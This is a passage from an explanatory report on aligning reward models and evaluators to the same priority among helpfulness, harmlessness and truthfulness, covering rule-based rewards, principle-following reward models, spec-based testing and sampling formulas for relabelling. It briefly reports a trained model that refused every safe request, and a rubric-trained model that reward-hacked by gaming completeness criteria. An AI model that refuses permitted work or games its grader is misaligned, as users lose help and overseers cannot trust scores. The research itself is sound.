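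Later methods address some of these weaknesses. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a 2025 method called HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee, and a 2026 method called RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text, so a developer could change the priority without retraining the model or relabelling the data.

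Neither Meta nor Dai and colleagues trained a separate reward model for truthfulness. To apply InstructGPT's evaluation priority with separate models, a developer would need a third set of labels and a second threshold or limit.

### Written rules in place of safety labels

OpenAI's researchers later replaced most human safety labels with rules. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) explains that safety labels are costly to maintain and can become outdated, because a developer revises its guidelines as models improve and users change their behaviour. Correcting the labels often means relabelling or collecting new data.

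Their method starts from reward-model labels in which raters judged helpfulness only, on prompts with no unsafe requests. The safety priority comes in afterwards:

1. The researchers write a policy that sorts requests into three types: refuse briefly, decline with care (for users who mention self-harm, for example), or comply.
2. They break the policy into yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental towards the user".
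3. A language model acts as the grader and estimates the probability φ_i that each statement is true.
4. A weighted sum of these probabilities joins the helpfulness score:

$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i \varphi_i$$

To fit the weights w_i, the researchers had a language model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts, with a known order from ideal to unacceptable. The procedure penalises any pair in which the better response doesn't score at least one point higher. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to improve the grader's prompts. If the policy changed, a developer would edit the rules, check the grader and fit the weights again.

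The researchers compared this with adding human safety labels, and evaluated the resulting policies themselves without seeing which model had written which response:

| Source of the safety training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness labels only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

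F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it treats unsafe content and needless refusals as equally important. The model trained with the rules scores higher on F1, but an evaluator who puts harmlessness first would prefer the model trained on human labels, which produced no unsafe content. A developer can therefore bring back a priority split by choosing a summary score that weighs the values differently from the rules.

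In another comparison, a smaller model trained on old safety data with outdated labels reached an F1 of 87.7 on an automatic evaluation, and adding the rules raised this to 94.2. The reward model still reflected the old labels, but the rules largely outweighed them.

The first attempt with human labels also went wrong, and the trained model refused every safe request in the test set. The raters' instructions had not specified how often the responses to safe requests should include a refusal for raters to mark down. As a result, the data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. Safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data but still taught the policy to refuse. The researchers fixed this by adding refusals as bad examples, and the table above uses the corrected version. Giving raters the right priority is therefore not enough if the responses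 they compare include too few refusals of safe requests.

Written rules can also cause a mismatch. The automatic evaluation used the same graded statements as the training, so a grader's mistake could raise both the reward and the evaluation score. Mu and colleagues acknowledge this and ran the human evaluation partly for that reason. They expect rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks, such as judging an essay.

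*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case in which rules covered such tasks incompletely. A trained model beat its starting point when judges used the written criteria, but lost to it when judges of the same kind compared the responses as a whole. The criteria rewarded completeness more directly than they penalised wordiness, factual errors and irrelevance. Better graders didn't solve this, because the criteria themselves left things out. The effect was close to that of using different priorities for training and evaluation, though nobody intended it.

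### A reward model that reads the priority

A reward model can receive a priority as text instead of learning it from labels. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model that takes a written principle, a prompt and several responses, and explains, scores and ranks the responses by that principle. A developer could switch from "helpfulness first" to "truthfulness and harmlessness first" without changing the reward model.

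The researchers wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for a test. Four large language models ranked responses under each test principle, and a program extracted an order that most of the models supported. Two people then checked each ranking, and the researchers kept only those that both accepted. The test contains 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

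| Model | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, given the principle | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| Its starting model, given the principle | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything without principles in training or use | 67.4% |
| Three conventional reward models | 63.0–71.4% |

Giving a model the principle clearly improves its rankings, but the best models still misrank nearly one pair in five. Few of the principles resemble a choice between obeying a user and preventing harm, so the test provides little evidence of how such a model would handle InstructGPT's two priorities.

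An experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer. It uses pairs from the RM-Bench benchmark, each with a short correct response and a long, well-formatted wrong one. The researchers varied only how the principle prioritized length and accuracy. The model scored 82.5% with "accuracy only", 81.6% with accuracy first and length as a tie-break, and notably lower when the two had equal weight. But RM-Bench always counts the accurate response as right, so a model that followed a length-first principle should score badly. The test therefore can't show that the model would follow either priority equally well. Testing that would require changing the answer key along with the principle.

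Principles that only listed the goals could work worse than the vague principle "Good responses are preferred", and the best results came from rules for handling conflicts between goals. A principle that only named helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness would therefore probably do poorly. InstructGPT's evaluation rule at least covers conflicts, although what counts as "slightly" less harmful would still depend on the reward model.

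Yu and colleagues tried the method in training by adjusting Qwen3-8B, an open language model, with one written principle and 2,000 prompts. Under the principle, the model was to refuse harmful requests, refuse as few safe ones as possible, and refuse gently while offering alternatives. The adjusted model kept a high refusal rate on unsafe requests, refused slightly fewer safe ones than before, and offered alternatives more often.

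Developers could also let a model write its own principles, but then they wouldn't control the priority. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that self-generated principles barely improved a model's judgments, but helped significantly once the researchers kept only those that led to the known correct answers. When values conflict, there are no correct answers to filter by until somebody chooses the priority.

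The reward model and the evaluators can still apply different priorities if they interpret a written principle differently, and current tests tend to remove the cases that would reveal this. Yu and colleagues dropped rankings that either checker rejected. PrincipleBench, a set of 487 samples in *RLBFF* (2025), includes a judgment only if all three annotators agreed on it. This filtering makes the answer keys more reliable, but it also makes reward models look more dependable than they would be on disputed cases.

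### One document for training and grading

A developer can also take both sets of instructions from one public document. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic trains Claude using its constitution. Outsiders can then check a model against the standard its developer claims to use, which they couldn't do with InstructGPT because its training instructions were unpublished.

*SpecEval* (2025) automates such a check. Its software turns statements from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's documents into test prompts, and language models judge whether the responses comply with those statements. The researchers tested 16 models from six developers on 2,360 prompts. OpenAI's models did comparatively well on statements about avoiding judgmental refusals and presenting varied political opinions.

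A model may comply with statements about helpfulness and care when each is tested separately, even though its developer and its graders disagree about which should prevail for the landlord's threatening letter. To look for such a split, a tester needs prompts in which two statements conflict and a document that specifies which one prevails. *From Constitutions to Control* warns that neither constitutions nor preference data resolve how to balance competing objectives. An explicit reward model with a visible weight for each behaviour makes that balance easier to see and revise, but someone still has to choose the weights.

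Two graders may also apply the same text differently, so giving both the same document won't guarantee a shared priority if a developer trains with one and evaluates with the other. Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes on their yes-or-no statements and compared the answers with the researchers' labels. Average accuracy rose from 43.8% for the smallest grader to 93.6% for the largest. Even the largest was right only 82.9% of the time about whether a response fully complied with a request, a judgment central to most conflicts over helpfulness.

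*SpecEval* notes that OpenAI updates its Model Spec frequently, so training labels may also be based on an older version than the evaluation. Researchers therefore need to record which version they used, as *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) does by citing the version of 11 April 2025. Developers can then identify which labels to check and update any that are out of date.

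### Relabelling a sample

Before changing its training method, a developer can measure how much its two priorities conflict by relabelling a sample of the training pairs. This remedy takes the least work because it needs no new model.

The developer draws pairs at random, at most one per prompt, and divides them into two groups of n. Raters relabel the first group under the training priority and the second under the evaluation priority, without seeing the original labels. The same raters should work on both groups. If d₀ is the share of labels that change in the first group and d₁ is the share in the second, the conflict share is again c = (d₁ − d₀)/(1 − 2d₀), under the same assumptions about slips.

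For a 95% margin of error of m, standard sampling theory gives approximately

$$n = \frac{1.96^2}{m^2} \cdot \frac{d_0(1-d_0) + d_1(1-d_1)}{(1-2d_0)^2}$$

This simplified formula somewhat overstates the number of labels needed. For the earlier example of a 7% conflict share, with d₀ at 15%, d₁ at about 20%, and a margin of 5 percentage points, the numerator is 0.1275 + 0.1594 and the denominator is 0.49. So n is about 900, or 1,800 new labels in all.

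That assumes the original raters do the relabelling. If other people do it, d₀ also includes ordinary disagreement between raters, and the sample has to grow:

| Labels that change under the same priority | Pairs needed in each group | Changed labels in the second group that are real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (perfectly steady raters) | 100 | 100% |
| 15% (invented) | 900 | 30% |
| 27.4% (disagreement among InstructGPT's training raters) | 3,100 | 17% |
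| 38.35% (disagreement on one overall preference in Safe RLHF) | 13,500 | 11% |

For InstructGPT, the third row would require about 6,200 single comparisons, far less work than ranking all the training responses again. The estimate would still be rough. If it were 7%, the true conflict share could be anywhere from 2% to 12%. That is precise enough to rule out a share of 25%, but halving the margin of error would take four times as many labels.

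A random sample also contains few sensitive prompts, which matter most. If 7% of prompts are sensitive, 900 pairs include only about 63 of them. The developer can sample sensitive prompts separately, then weight each group's results by its share of all prompts. If the conflict share is 40% on sensitive prompts and 2% on the rest, the overall share is 0.07 × 40% + 0.93 × 2%, or just under 5%. The separate figures are more useful than the total because the developer can use them to see where new labels or a stricter rule would help.

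The developer may want to keep the conflict pairs as a test set for future reward models. It shouldn't keep every pair whose label changed, because even with the original raters, about 70% of those changes would be slips (last column of the table). Several raters should label each changed pair again under both priorities, and the test set should include only pairs whose labels reverse consistently.
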